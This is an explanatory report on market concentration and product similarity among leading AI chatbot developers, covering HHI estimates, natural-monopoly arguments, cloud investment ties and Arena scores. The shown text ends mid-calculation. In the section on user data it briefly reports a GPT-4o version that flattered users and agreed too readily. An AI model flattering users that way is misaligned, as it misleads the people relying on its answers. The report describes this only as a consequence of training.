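# Have the leading AI chatbots converged? Market concentration and product similarity among large generative AI developers

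## What would it mean for chatbots to have converged?

An AI chatbot is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks for a person who types or speaks to it in ordinary language. OpenAI made chatbots popular with ChatGPT, released in November 2022, and a handful of other companies now offer similar products. Google has Gemini, Anthropic has Claude, Microsoft has Copilot, and xAI, now part of SpaceX, has Grok. Meta builds an assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram. DeepSeek and Moonshot in China and Mistral in France also offer chatbots. These products look much alike to a casual user. Engineers, investors and journalists have disagreed since 2023 about whether they have converged, largely because people use the word to mean several different things.

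### Company, model, API and product

People use the name Claude loosely, for the company, the model, the chatbot or the API. The company is Anthropic. The model is a trained neural network, a large file of numbers (its parameters) that turns input text into output text, and Anthropic has trained a long series of them. The chatbot is the app or website people open, which adds conversation history, web search, file uploads and a subscription price to the model. The API is a paid interface that lets software developers send requests to the model from their own programs, usually at a price per million tokens (word pieces).

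Different companies run these layers more often than the brand names suggest. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) divides the API market into creators, which train models; inference providers, which run them on large computer clusters; and aggregators such as OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers one connection to hundreds of models. Anthropic sells Claude on its own platform and through the big cloud companies. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 48% of Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 came through its cloud providers.

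A company can offer a chatbot without owning the model inside it. Microsoft's Copilot has run on OpenAI's models for most of its existence. The venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) noted in *A Change in AI Strategy* that OpenAI had agreed with the hosting company Baseten to resell open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. He also cited Elon Musk's statement that Grok would use the best model for a task, not only the company's own. If Copilot and ChatGPT give similar answers because one model produces both, the similarity reflects a supply contract and is not evidence that rival laboratories have converged.

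### The economists' vocabulary

*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) described two possible markets for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. In one, the models are undifferentiated, and competition pushes prices down to the cost of serving one more request. In the other, customers prefer some developers to others, and developers can charge for that preference. Fradkin called which of the two holds an empirical question, and the answer depends on how a few terms are defined.

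Petrol is the usual example of a homogeneous product, one that buyers see as identical whoever sells it. With two stations on one corner, most drivers fill up at the cheaper. Vertical differentiation is a difference in quality that all buyers would rank the same way at equal prices: nobody prefers the phone battery that dies at noon. Horizontal differentiation is a difference on which buyers disagree, as they do about restaurants. Some people want Thai food and some want Italian, and neither group has made a mistake. One can write the value that buyer *i* gets from product *j* as

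$$u_{ij} = q_j + m_{ij} - p_j,$$

where $q_j$ is quality that everyone values alike, $m_{ij}$ is how well the product suits this particular buyer, and $p_j$ is the price. For petrol, $q$ is the same at every pump and $m$ is zero, so only $p$ is left. A seller who charges slightly more than the station opposite loses everyone, the station opposite faces the same threat, and each undercuts the other until the price reaches cost. Once $m$ varies from buyer to buyer, a seller can raise the price a little and lose only the people who were nearly indifferent anyway.

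Fradkin thinks the $m$ term matters especially for AI. Developers release better models many times a year, and none can expect to lead for long. If only quality mattered, each new leading model would take all its rivals' customers. His example was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. It cost $3 per million tokens, against $1.25 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark where Gemini scored 72.9%, yet software developers on OpenRouter used it more. He could not tell whether the reason was quality that the benchmark missed, the brand, or a better fit with particular coding tools. The comparison is a little unfair to Google, since OpenRouter at first carried only a free trial version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a cap on usage.

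Switching costs and lock-in describe the buyer's situation more than the product. A switching cost is what a person loses in money, time, data or habit by moving to a rival. Changing banks, for example, means setting up every standing payment again. People are locked in when switching costs are high enough to keep them with a company they no longer like. Companies want this. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes said that Anthropic needs to embed itself so deeply in its customers' work that leaving becomes almost impossible.

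Multihoming means using two or more competing products at the same time. People may do it because the products are interchangeable or because they differ. For a passenger with two ride-hailing apps, the products are probably interchangeable, since both apps send a car and the passenger takes the cheaper one. But Caswell (2026), in *Reddit users aren’t picking one AI chatbot anymore*, described enthusiasts who use ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for different jobs, so they multihome because they think the products differ.

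### Four tests

With these terms in hand, "the chatbots have converged" can mean any of four things, and each needs its own evidence.

Convergence can mean that the models are equally capable, succeeding at the same kinds of task at about the same rate. Evidence on this comes from scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, and from Arena scores, which are ratings computed from people's votes between two anonymous models' answers.

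Convergence can mean that the chatbots give similar answers. Equally capable chatbots may not do so, just as two students can both get 80% on an exam and miss different questions. A weak model and a strong one can also give similar answers, for example by suggesting the same bestseller when a user asks for a novel to read on holiday. Researchers call this similarity output homogeneity when a question has many good answers. For questions with one right answer, the counterpart is correlated errors, where different models give the same wrong answer more often than chance would produce.

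The claim may instead be that chatbots have similar features and terms, such as web search, memory, image generation, subscription prices, usage limits and rules on what the company may do with a user's data. This is the easiest kind of convergence to test, because most of it can be checked against a list. It is also the easiest to read too much into, because two products can offer the same feature with very different results.

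Finally, convergence can mean that users would accept one product in place of another. Economists measure this with the diversion ratio. If ChatGPT's price rose and 60 of every 100 subscribers who left switched to Gemini, the diversion ratio from ChatGPT to Gemini would be 60%. Substitutability depends on buyers' beliefs and what they would lose by switching, as well as on the product. Many shoppers, for example, pay more for a branded painkiller than for a generic with the same active ingredient.

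Open-weight models seem to pass the capability test for convergence, but buyers don't treat them as interchangeable with closed models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues matched models by benchmark score and found that open-weight ones cost about 90% less than closed ones (those available only on their creator's terms). Yet the open-weight share of tokens on OpenRouter stayed below 30%. If buyers saw the two as the same product, the cheaper models should have taken nearly all the business, particularly on a marketplace designed to make switching easy. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ in ways that intelligence scores do not capture. Another possibility is that the benchmarks exaggerate how good open-weight models are, in which case they fail the capability test too. The data cover only API requests, so the result cannot be extended to people who use ChatGPT directly.

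The result of all four tests can depend on whether they are applied at one moment or over time. *AI's endless game of thrones* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI looked unstoppable until the autumn of 2025, that Google's Gemini models then overtook it, that Anthropic had the upper hand by spring, and that OpenAI was closing the gap again within weeks. The leading models were unequal on almost any given day in that period, but no gap lasted. Two people could therefore disagree about whether the models had converged in the same year if one meant equality at a given moment and the other meant a tendency to catch up.

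### How the claim took shape

The best-known early version is a document that Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated inside the company in early April 2023 under the title "We Have No Moat". Fortune (2023) named him as the writer. A moat, in Warren Buffett's usage, is a lasting advantage that keeps competitors out. The newsletter SemiAnalysis published the leaked text on 4 May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* (Patel and Ahmad, 2023).

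Sernau argued that thousands of hobbyists iterating on small models would overtake a few companies retraining giant ones, and that customers would not pay for a restricted model once a free one was comparable. Someone had leaked the parameters of Meta's LLaMA model in early March, and outsiders could adapt it for about $100 in less than a day. They used a method called LoRA, which trains a small set of additional numbers and leaves the original model unchanged, so successive improvements can be combined. As evidence he cited a test of Koala, a small model from Berkeley, in which users either preferred Koala to ChatGPT or had no preference more than half the time. That is thin support, since the result depends heavily on counting "no preference" responses. Patel and Ahmad printed the text with a note that they disagreed with it, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in an interview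 that he thought it was genuine but rejected its conclusions. Judging by the later OpenRouter figures, Sernau was right that open-weight models would become very cheap for their quality but wrong, so far, that customers would switch to them for the lower price.

Sernau had written about capability and compared free models with paid ones. By early 2025, commentators were comparing the leading chatbots with each other. In *The AI Arms Race*, published in February just after xAI's Grok 3 had topped a user-voted ranking, Seitz (2025) of the University of Wisconsin argued that model quality was converging and that companies would have to stand out through user experience and practical applications. A month later, Anthropic added web search to Claude, and The Decoder named the trend in *Anthropic's Claude chatbot gets web search as "the great convergence" continues*. It reported that six chatbots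 now had very similar features at similar prices, and that when one added a feature, the rest usually followed within weeks. The Decoder thought the remaining differences were in how well the models perform and how easy they are to prompt, which is nearly the opposite of Seitz's view. Both pieces described convergence, but they disagreed about what had converged.

Ian Bogost argued in The Atlantic in March 2026 that generative AI has become a commodity, like soft drinks or facial tissues. A year earlier, he wrote, ChatGPT had been the Coke or Kleenex of chatbots, but competitors, above all Claude, were now advancing quickly. He noted that first movers in technology tend to fail or fall out of favour, and thought ChatGPT might do the same because of this commoditization. The blogger Jonathan Low (2026), who excerpted the essay, added that switching costs are low and that power may already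 have passed to gatekeepers such as Apple's App Store or suppliers such as Nvidia.

The comparison with soft drinks is useful, but it does not quite support calling chatbots a "commodity". Coke and Pepsi are similar drinks at similar prices, yet many people will drink only one of them. By the criteria above, their features are similar but many buyers don't treat them as substitutes, and their makers earn good profits from that loyalty.

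Investors and customers have since taken up the argument. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, said that some open models "are as good without the price tag". Tunguz suggested in October 2026 that AI models had just reached commodity status, because prices had fallen 41% since July while usage rose 50%. But he also reports that frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones) had slipped from 53% of tokens in August to the mid-40s, as companies moved to smaller and cheaper models. Buyers who accept lower quality for a lower price are responding to vertical differentiation, and their switching can lower the average price even if no models have become more alike. Tunguz also writes that no company can provide the best model for every use, which suggests that models, unlike commodities, are not interchangeable.

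### The case that they are drifting apart

Over the same period, other observers saw specialisation. Constellation Research's *OpenAI, Anthropic increasingly diverge as strategies evolve*, published after OpenAI launched its web browser, described OpenAI as mostly a consumer business and Anthropic as an enterprise one. Hoyos, in *How Big Tech Is Rewriting Its LLM Strategy*, saw the large developers diverging in efficiency, personality and openness. SMACNA, a US association of sheet-metal and air-conditioning contractors, compared the products in a note to its members, *March AI Reality Check* (2026). According to the note, ChatGPT packs ever more into the model itself, Claude comes with a small family of tools for coding and office work, and Gemini connects to little as a chatbot but is built into Google's email, browser and search.

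Much of this is compatible with the convergence claim, because it concerns packaging and customers, while Seitz and Sernau were writing about models. Where the two do conflict, specialisation may not last. Liang reported in *OpenAI shifts to enterprise, Anthropic advances; Google Gemini leads consumer AI* that business customers increasingly favoured Anthropic in 2026 and that OpenAI was turning towards the same customers. Specialisation is a weak reason to expect lasting variety if rivals can copy it within a year.

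### Few sellers and similar products

People who worry that the chatbots are alike often also worry that a few companies make them. Market concentration, meaning few sellers, and product similarity can occur separately. Thousands of farms grow the same wheat, while three companies dominate game consoles and Nintendo's is quite unlike the other two. Both can also be present, as in a town where two petrol stations sell the same fuel, or absent, as among a city's many and varied restaurants.

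Writing about AI can easily confuse market concentration with product similarity. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026), a paper on AI agents as buyers, links the uniform choices of such agents to a "concentrated LLM ecosystem" whose leading models have overlapping training texts, similar architectures and related methods of alignment (training a model to behave as its makers intend). Most of that explanation depends on what the models share rather than on how many companies make them. Fifty developers training on the same copy of the web could produce fifty similar models, while three with different data and aims might not. If a court split the largest developer in two, both companies would have the same model on the day of the split.

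The API market includes both models that many companies sell and models that a single company controls. Demirer and colleagues counted 43 model creators on OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 85 by December. Most of the newcomers offered open-weight models, while the number of closed-model creators stayed roughly stable. Some open-weight models are available from more than 20 companies, so a buyer can get the identical model from any of them and choose on price, speed and reliability. Each closed model comes from one creator, which decides who may host it and on what terms, and its price tends to be higher and steadier.

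## How concentrated is the market, and why are there so few leading developers?

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all firms' market shares in percentage points. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. A market split equally among four firms scores 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so one firm with 40% of the market adds 1,600 points, while eight firms that split the same 40% equally add 200 in total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

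### The index for chatbots

The most widely quoted shares come from Sensor Tower, a company that sells data on app and website use. Nolan (2026), in *AI's free-for-all phase may be coming to an end*, gave its figures for the end of May 2026: ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market for AI assistants, Gemini 27.7% and Claude about 10.3%. No other assistant reached 5%, according to Tech Digest's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% as AI competition intensifies* (2026). The three largest alone give

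$$46.4^2 + 27.7^2 + 10.3^2 \approx 2{,}153 + 767 + 106 = 3{,}026.$$

The other 15.6% of the market can add at most about 75 points because each firm in it is so small. The index is therefore between 3,026 and roughly 3,100, equivalent to a market split among slightly more than three equal-sized firms. Under the 2023 Merger Guidelines of the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The chatbot market also exceeds the 2,500 threshold in the 2010 guidelines. The agencies use these thresholds to screen mergers, and exceeding them does not mean that any firm has broken the law.

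These are shares of people, which is not the usual basis for HHI. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) describes the measure as unique users across mobile app and web, so somebody who uses ChatGPT on both phone and laptop counts once for ChatGPT, and presumably again for Claude if they use that too. This overlap affects the challengers' shares more than the leader's. Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026), a monthly brief from another app-data company, found that 58.3% of Claude's US app users in January also used ChatGPT, while only 1.4% of ChatGPT's users also used Claude. Claude's audience share counts each of these shared users in full, though they may do most of their chatting elsewhere.

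### How the answer changes with the measure

Counting visits instead of people raises the index. PPC Land's *ChatGPT drops to 52.7% as Claude triples its AI traffic share* (2026) reported Similarweb's estimates of each chatbot's share of worldwide visits to chatbot websites. In May 2026 ChatGPT had 52.7%, Gemini 27.3%, Claude 8.9%, DeepSeek 4.0%, Grok 2.8%, Copilot 2.0% and Perplexity 1.3%. The squares of these shares add up to about 3,630.

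Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that Similarweb's web figures leave out the apps, where ChatGPT is strongest. The search-marketing firm Graphite adds web visits to mobile sessions, a method described in its *Five Percent*. It estimated that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions across six chatbots in September 2026, which EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reported as a share of more than 81%. That share implies an HHI of at least 6,600.

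Most of the gap between 46% and 81% probably comes from how often people return. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026) put monthly use at about 215 minutes per user for ChatGPT, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying those minutes by the audience shares gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time people spend on the three, Gemini 20% and Claude 9%. This estimate is rough, because the minutes and the audiences may not cover exactly the same people, but it accounts for more than half of the gap.

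Market shares also depend on which products are counted. Apptopia estimates shares of daily users of chatbot apps in the United States, and it left Meta AI out until the July edition of its brief, *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). By August, Meta AI had 17.7% and Gemini 17.2%, according to the September edition. Without Meta AI, Gemini's share would have been about 21% with the same number of users. A small firm's share can also vary widely between measures. Grok had 15.2% in the app data that Fortune (2026) reported in February, but 2.8% of web visits in May. Shares differ by geography too. EMARKETER's *Gemini gains ground on ChatGPT with 25% US DAU share* gave ChatGPT 42% of daily app users in the United States and 57% worldwide.

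| Measure | Date | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily app users, US (Apptopia) | April 2026 | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% | at least 2,250 |
| Unique users, app and web, worldwide (Sensor Tower) | May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% | 3,026 to 3,100 |
| Website visits, worldwide (PPC Land) | May 2026 | 52.7% | 27.3% | 8.9% | about 3,630 |
| Web and app sessions, six chatbots (EconoTimes) | September 2026 | over 81% | – | – | at least 6,600 |

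Every row is above 1,800, so the consumer chatbot market can safely be called highly concentrated. The degree of concentration is much less certain, and so is the trend, because the rows come from different months.

Anthropic does much better when developers are ranked by revenue. Claude had 8% as many app users as ChatGPT but took 21.8% of the revenue, according to Sina's *全球AI App收入榜单来了，Claude用8%的用户收到21%的钱* (2026), a ranking of AI apps by revenue. If both percentages are relative to ChatGPT, an average Claude user brings in about 2.7 times as much as an average ChatGPT user. This fits Sensor Tower data reported by Nolan, which show that 13% of Claude's users pay for a plan, the highest rate of any assistant.

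App revenue leaves out most of what businesses buy. The API brings in about 45% of Anthropic's revenue (Rijo, 2026, *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*), and visitor counts don't include API use. Apptopia's June brief put Claude at roughly 17% of the US consumer app market and noted that its share among enterprises was far higher. A full HHI by revenue is hard to calculate because Google, Microsoft and Meta report their chatbot income as part of much larger businesses.

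Token counts can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making the market look more open than it is when measured by spending. Suppose that open-weight models had 30% of the tokens on OpenRouter, roughly the highest share that Demirer and colleagues observed, and that every closed token cost ten times as much as an open one. Open-weight models would then receive 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 10), or about 4%, of the spending.

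### ChatGPT's falling share

Concentration fell sharply between 2024 and mid-2026, whatever the measure. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) reports Sensor Tower data in which ChatGPT's share of users fell from 65.3% in December 2024 to 52.8% in December 2025 and 46.4% in May 2026. That is about one percentage point a month in 2025 and slightly more in 2026. ChatGPT had a higher share in Similarweb's web data, with 76.4% of visits in June 2025, when Gemini had 8.9% and Claude 1.6%. The HHI for web visits was about 5,960 that month and fell by more than 2,300 points in under a year.

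ChatGPT lost share mainly because others grew. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) describes its visits as roughly flat while average monthly visits to the whole category rose 70%. Similarweb's *ChatGPT vs Claude vs Gemini vs Perplexity* (2026) says ChatGPT's visits climbed steadily, so "flat" may understate their growth. Over those eleven months, Gemini gained 18.4 points and Claude 7.3, together slightly more than the 23.7 that ChatGPT lost, because DeepSeek and Perplexity also lost share. Most of the fall in concentration therefore came from share moving from OpenAI to Google, one of the largest companies in the world. This shift lowers the index and in one sense makes the market more competitive, but it does not reflect the arrival of many small rivals.

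The newest figures suggest that the decline in ChatGPT's share has slowed, at least among US app users. Apptopia reported that ChatGPT's share of daily users rose in June 2026 for the first time in eleven months, although its number of users fell. Claude's share of US daily app users rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July, helped in March by many people leaving ChatGPT over OpenAI's agreement with the US Department of War. In August Claude's daily users fell 7% and its share fell to 14.4%. Graphite's 81% for September also suggests that ChatGPT is not in steep decline. The fall from 65% to 46% is therefore a poor basis for predicting when ChatGPT will become one chatbot among many.

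### Training costs and natural monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more. Water pipes are the standard example, since nobody gains from a second set under the same street. Several scholars have argued that AI models are like this. In a 2023 paper for the Brookings Institution, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly. They urged competition authorities to keep the market open to challengers and to stop a monopoly in models from spreading into the products built on them. The law professors Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have made the longest case for this view. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an essay in the Minnesota Law Review's online edition, summarises their case and replies to it.

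The argument starts from costs. Training a model is a fixed cost: the developer pays it once, whether ten people use the result or a billion. Answering a question costs a little each time. If training costs $F$ and each unit of use costs $c$, then serving a quantity $Q$ costs

$$C(Q) = F + cQ,$$

and the average cost of a unit is $F/Q + c$, which keeps falling as $Q$ grows. Two firms splitting the same customers would pay $2F + cQ$, so society spends an extra $F$ for the privilege of having both.

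Goldstein and Salib repeat a speculative estimate that training GPT-5 cost $1 billion. ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so the training cost would be about $1.10 per user. A newcomer that spent the same amount and attracted nine million users would have to recover $111 from each. It would struggle to charge that much if its chatbot were no better than ChatGPT.

If the two products are identical, the price falls to $c$, as it does for petrol, and neither firm recovers $F$. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with two factories, either of which could make all the ping pong balls the world wants. One of them eventually closes, or nobody builds the second. So the more alike the chatbots are, the fewer of them the market can support. If personal fit, the term $m$, varies from buyer to buyer, prices can stay above $c$ and several firms can survive. Goldstein and Salib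 likewise observe that some people will keep paying for both ChatGPT and Claude even if one of them is better or cheaper on average.

Their main reply is that the fixed cost $F$ matters only relative to demand. They estimate that serving ChatGPT's users costs about $5 billion a year, and OpenAI expected more than $13 billion in revenue in 2025. With $F$ at $1 billion and the cost of serving users at $5 billion, one firm could serve everybody for $6 billion and two for $7 billion, a waste of about 17%. If use grew tenfold and $F$ stayed the same, one firm would need $51 billion and two would need $52 billion, a waste of about 2%.

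The argument's weak point is its assumption that $F$ stays constant. A single training run is only part of what a frontier developer spends, and it gives the developer a lead of only months. Goldstein and Salib concede in a footnote that the frontier companies lose money, and attribute the losses to heavy spending on research and growth. But they also say that rivals match a frontier model within about six months, so a company that stopped spending would soon fall behind. Research is therefore a recurring cost of staying at the frontier. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton described how, where firms can win customers by spending more on quality, a bigger market leads to bigger budgets but not necessarily to more firms. That would explain, without a natural monopoly, why AI still has only a handful of leaders after demand has grown so much.

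### How cheaply can others follow?

The field is much more crowded behind the leaders. Goldstein and Salib count OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI at the frontier, with developers such as Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen close behind, whose models would have led the field half a year earlier. They give two reasons to expect this to continue.

The cost of training a model to a given level of performance falls over time. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI that the computing required halves about every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $100 million to train would cost $12.5 million two years later. Actual costs have fallen faster. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train, while DeepSeek reported a little over $5 million for its considerably better V3 model in late 2024. Critics have objected that the $5 million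 leaves out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's published figure leaves out research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's run for about the same money because its methods are public.

The other reason is that extra computing brings diminishing returns. Performance grows roughly as a power of the computing used in training, $P \propto C^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is small. If $\alpha$ were 0.1, doubling performance would take $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times the computing. The same relationship helps rivals, since one with a tenth of the leader's computing would reach $10^{-0.1}$, or 79%, of the leader's performance.

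Whether 79% is good enough depends on the buyer. Goldstein and Salib argue that a frontier developer can charge monopoly prices only for tasks that no open-weight model can do yet. On OpenRouter, most of the business stayed with closed models even though much cheaper models matched them on benchmarks, which is discouraging for the followers. Cheap followers make the wider market competitive, but they don't necessarily reduce concentration at the frontier.

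### Does user data lock in the leader?

The second part of the natural-monopoly argument resembles the usual account of social media. A popular chatbot collects more conversations, which the developer uses to improve the model. The better model attracts more users, and eventually competitors can't overcome a small early lead. Narechania stressed that the first developer to reach the market gets this data before any competitor.

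Goldstein and Salib think the argument is out of date. Until late 2024, developers improved models mostly by training them on more human writing. Since then the main method has been reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. The scarce input is now good problems and virtual environments to practise in, which engineers build. They add that user data can even do harm, citing a version of GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily after OpenAI trained it too much on their preferences.

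They add that the earlier analyses all predate both this change and the release of DeepSeek's models. That is fair for Narechania and Sitaraman's work but too sweeping for the whole literature, since the list of earlier analyses includes a paper from October 2025. Reinforcement learning weakens the data loop but slightly strengthens the argument from economies of scale, because a set of practice environments is a fixed cost that a developer pays once and spreads over all its users. However, reasoning models write out long chains of steps before they answer, which raises the cost of each reply. When $c$ rises relative to $F$, the largest firm's advantage shrinks.

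The market data are probably the best test of the loop. In June 2025 ChatGPT received more than three-quarters of all visits to chatbot websites, so it must have been collecting far more conversations than anyone else. If those conversations had been decisive, its lead should have widened, but it lost 24 percentage points of share over the following year. Much of that share went to Claude, which had started at 1.6%. Google is a less clear test because it has plenty of other kinds of data.

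### Chips and the companies that rent them

Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj argued in *Old Moats for New Models* (2024) that if rivals can copy a model within months, the lasting advantages may lie in what surrounds it. They borrowed two ideas from the economics of innovation. Appropriability is a firm's ability to keep control of the knowledge it creates, and complementary assets are the other things a firm needs to profit from that knowledge, such as computing infrastructure. They thought the market would probably become concentrated because a few incumbents controlled the complementary assets, as in earlier technological upheavals. People sometimes cite *Old Moats for New Models* against the idea that AI is unprecedented. Its three authors see a different bottleneck from Vipra and Korinek but are no more optimistic about competition.

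Computing is the obvious bottleneck, because training and running large models takes specialised chips whose supply depends on a few companies. ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in Taiwan uses them to manufacture most of the leading chips, and Nvidia designs the chips that most developers want. Cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, buy these chips in bulk and rent them out. A start-up that wants to build a large model therefore needs a supplier with chips available, as well as money.

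Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave chips and cloud computing out of their case against monopoly, and they agree that both markets look substantially more concentrated than the market for models. They take no position on whether that concentration will last, since AMD, Intel and Google are all trying to take business from Nvidia. Such moves are hard to judge. Google's own chips, called TPUs, weaken Nvidia's position, for example, but they also give Google a supply that a developer without a chip business cannot match.

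### Investment ties between cloud firms and developers

OpenAI and Anthropic began without data centres of their own, so they partnered with companies that had them. Microsoft invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic. Typically, the cloud company invests money, the developer commits to buying computing from it, and the cloud company gets to sell the developer's models to its own customers. Some of the investment comes back to the cloud company as revenue. Cloud providers still bring in nearly half of Anthropic's revenue.

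These ties have helped create competition. Goldstein and Salib write that Google was the obvious candidate for an AI monopoly in 2017, because it had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had the money and computers to exploit it. OpenAI and Anthropic overtook Google with money from outside investors. Goldstein and Salib treat these investments as ordinary finance, and note that none of the big investors owns or controls the start-ups outright and that Microsoft and OpenAI quarrel as often as they collaborate.

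The ties nevertheless make the HHI an incomplete measure, since it treats each firm as independent. Google earns money when people use Gemini and also, through its stake, when Anthropic does well, so it has somewhat less to gain from taking Claude's customers. When two firms merge, the index rises by twice the product of their shares. If Google controlled Anthropic completely, the HHI based on Sensor Tower's figures would rise by 2 × 27.7 × 10.3, or about 570 points, to roughly 3,600. Google holds only a minority stake, so the true effect on competition lies somewhere between zero and that increase. Amazon, already an investor in Anthropic, also invested in its rival OpenAI, joining Nvidia and SoftBank in a $110 billion funding round in February 2026.

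### Distribution through products people already use

A company that owns a popular product can put a chatbot inside it. Users then have nothing to install and often nothing extra to pay, and most people leave default settings alone. Google can put Gemini in Android, Search and Workspace (its email and office software), Microsoft can put Copilot in Windows and Microsoft 365 (which includes Word and Excel), and Meta can put Meta AI in WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. An independent developer has to win each user separately. Competition authorities have begun to examine whether the owners of popular products keep rival chatbots out of them.

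Gemini is the strongest evidence that building a chatbot into existing products helps it gain users. Huang attributes its gains in Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea partly to Android and Google's other services. Similarweb dates the sharp rise in visits to Gemini's site to about September 2025, when Google was pushing the product deeper into Search. The timing suggests that this integration helped, but Google was also releasing better models in those months, and the traffic data cannot separate the two causes. Similarweb's comparison of Google's AI features comes a little closer to isolating the effect of integration. Use of AI Overviews, the summaries that appear automatically above search results, has kept climbing, while AI Mode, which people have to choose, grew quickly and then levelled off.

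Microsoft has gained much less from its distribution network, though it is one of the best in software. Copilot had 1.9% of chatbot web visits in June 2025 and 2.0% in May 2026, despite being built into Windows and Office. Daily US users of its consumer app fell 84% between March and July 2026, from 1.1 million to 181,000, and in August Microsoft merged the app into the business version. These counts exclude people who use Copilot inside Word or Excel, so they probably understate its reach among office workers.

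Apptopia's August edition reported that Meta AI had about 18% of daily chatbot app users in the United States in July 2026, but that they spent about 9.5 minutes a day in the app, compared with 22 for ChatGPT's users. By the following month, more than half of Meta AI's users were dropping out. Gemini's users also return less often than Claude's, although Gemini has many times more of them. Having a chatbot already on their phones seems to get people to try it but does little to make them use it regularly.

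Claude's growth shows that a developer can break into the top three without owning a phone system or an office suite. Visits to its website rose 540% by Similarweb's count, only 0.46% of them came from paid advertising, and nearly three-quarters of visitors went straight to the site. But Anthropic had already raised billions of dollars and secured computing capacity from two of the largest cloud companies, so its success is weak evidence of how a newcomer without such backing would fare.

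## Are the leading models equally capable?

People who say the leading models are now equally capable usually cite the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), the yearly survey of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Stanford HAI concludes, mainly from March 2026 Arena scores, that the gap between the top models is shrinking. Arena, formerly LMArena, is a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

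Anthropic's best model had 1,503 points that month, xAI's 1,495, Google's 1,494 and OpenAI's 1,481. Alibaba followed with 1,449, DeepSeek with 1,424, Mistral with 1,416 and Meta with 1,335.

Four leading companies are within 25 points of each other, although *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us*, a United Nations University digest, puts the number at six. Anthropic and OpenAI are 22 points apart, while Alibaba is 54 points behind Anthropic and DeepSeek is 79 behind. The two numbers are easy to confuse because Stanford HAI mentions the four companies within 25 points and then, in the next sentence, lists six that "occupy the top tier". That list covers only selected companies. It leaves out ByteDance, whose Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464 points, and Zhipu, whose GLM-5 had 1,454, though both models beat Alibaba's best.

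### From points to votes

Arena's scale comes from chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. If a model leads another by $d$ points, the share of votes it should win, leaving ties aside, is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}.$$

When two models have the same score, $P$ is 50%. A 25-point gap gives $P = 1/(1 + 10^{-25/400})$, or about 53.6%, so if 100 people compared the first and last models in a 25-point cluster, about 54 would prefer the first. In March, the best US model led the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, by 39 points, which gives 55.6%.

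The leaders used to be much further apart. In early 2023, OpenAI's best model had 1,322 points and Google's had 1,117, a gap large enough for OpenAI's model to win 76% of comparisons between the two. A year before the March 2026 scores, first and fourth place were 97 points apart, enough for the leader to win 64% of the time. The gap is now 22 points, which lowers that rate to 53%.

Stanford HAI also expresses the 39-point gap between the United States and China as 2.7%, but the percentage is not meaningful because Arena's formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would reduce the percentage to 1.6% without changing any of the formula's predictions.

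Small gaps are also hard to measure. With $n$ votes between two equally good models, chance typically shifts each model's share of the vote by about $50/\sqrt{n}$ percentage points. It would take roughly 1,000 votes to be fairly confident that a lead of 22 rating points is real, and about 6,000 for the 9-point gap between Anthropic and Google. Arena collects enough votes to detect such gaps between popular models, but Stanford HAI notes that the margins of error still overlap for many of the top 15. By Arena's ratings, the four leaders were nearly equal in March.

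### What the votes miss

Whether they were equally *capable* is harder to say, because most requests on a public website are short and ordinary. Suppose that on 90% of requests two models answer equally well, so the votes split evenly, and that on the remaining 10% the stronger model wins 86% of the time. Its overall share is

$$0.9 \times 50\% + 0.1 \times 86\% = 53.6\%,$$

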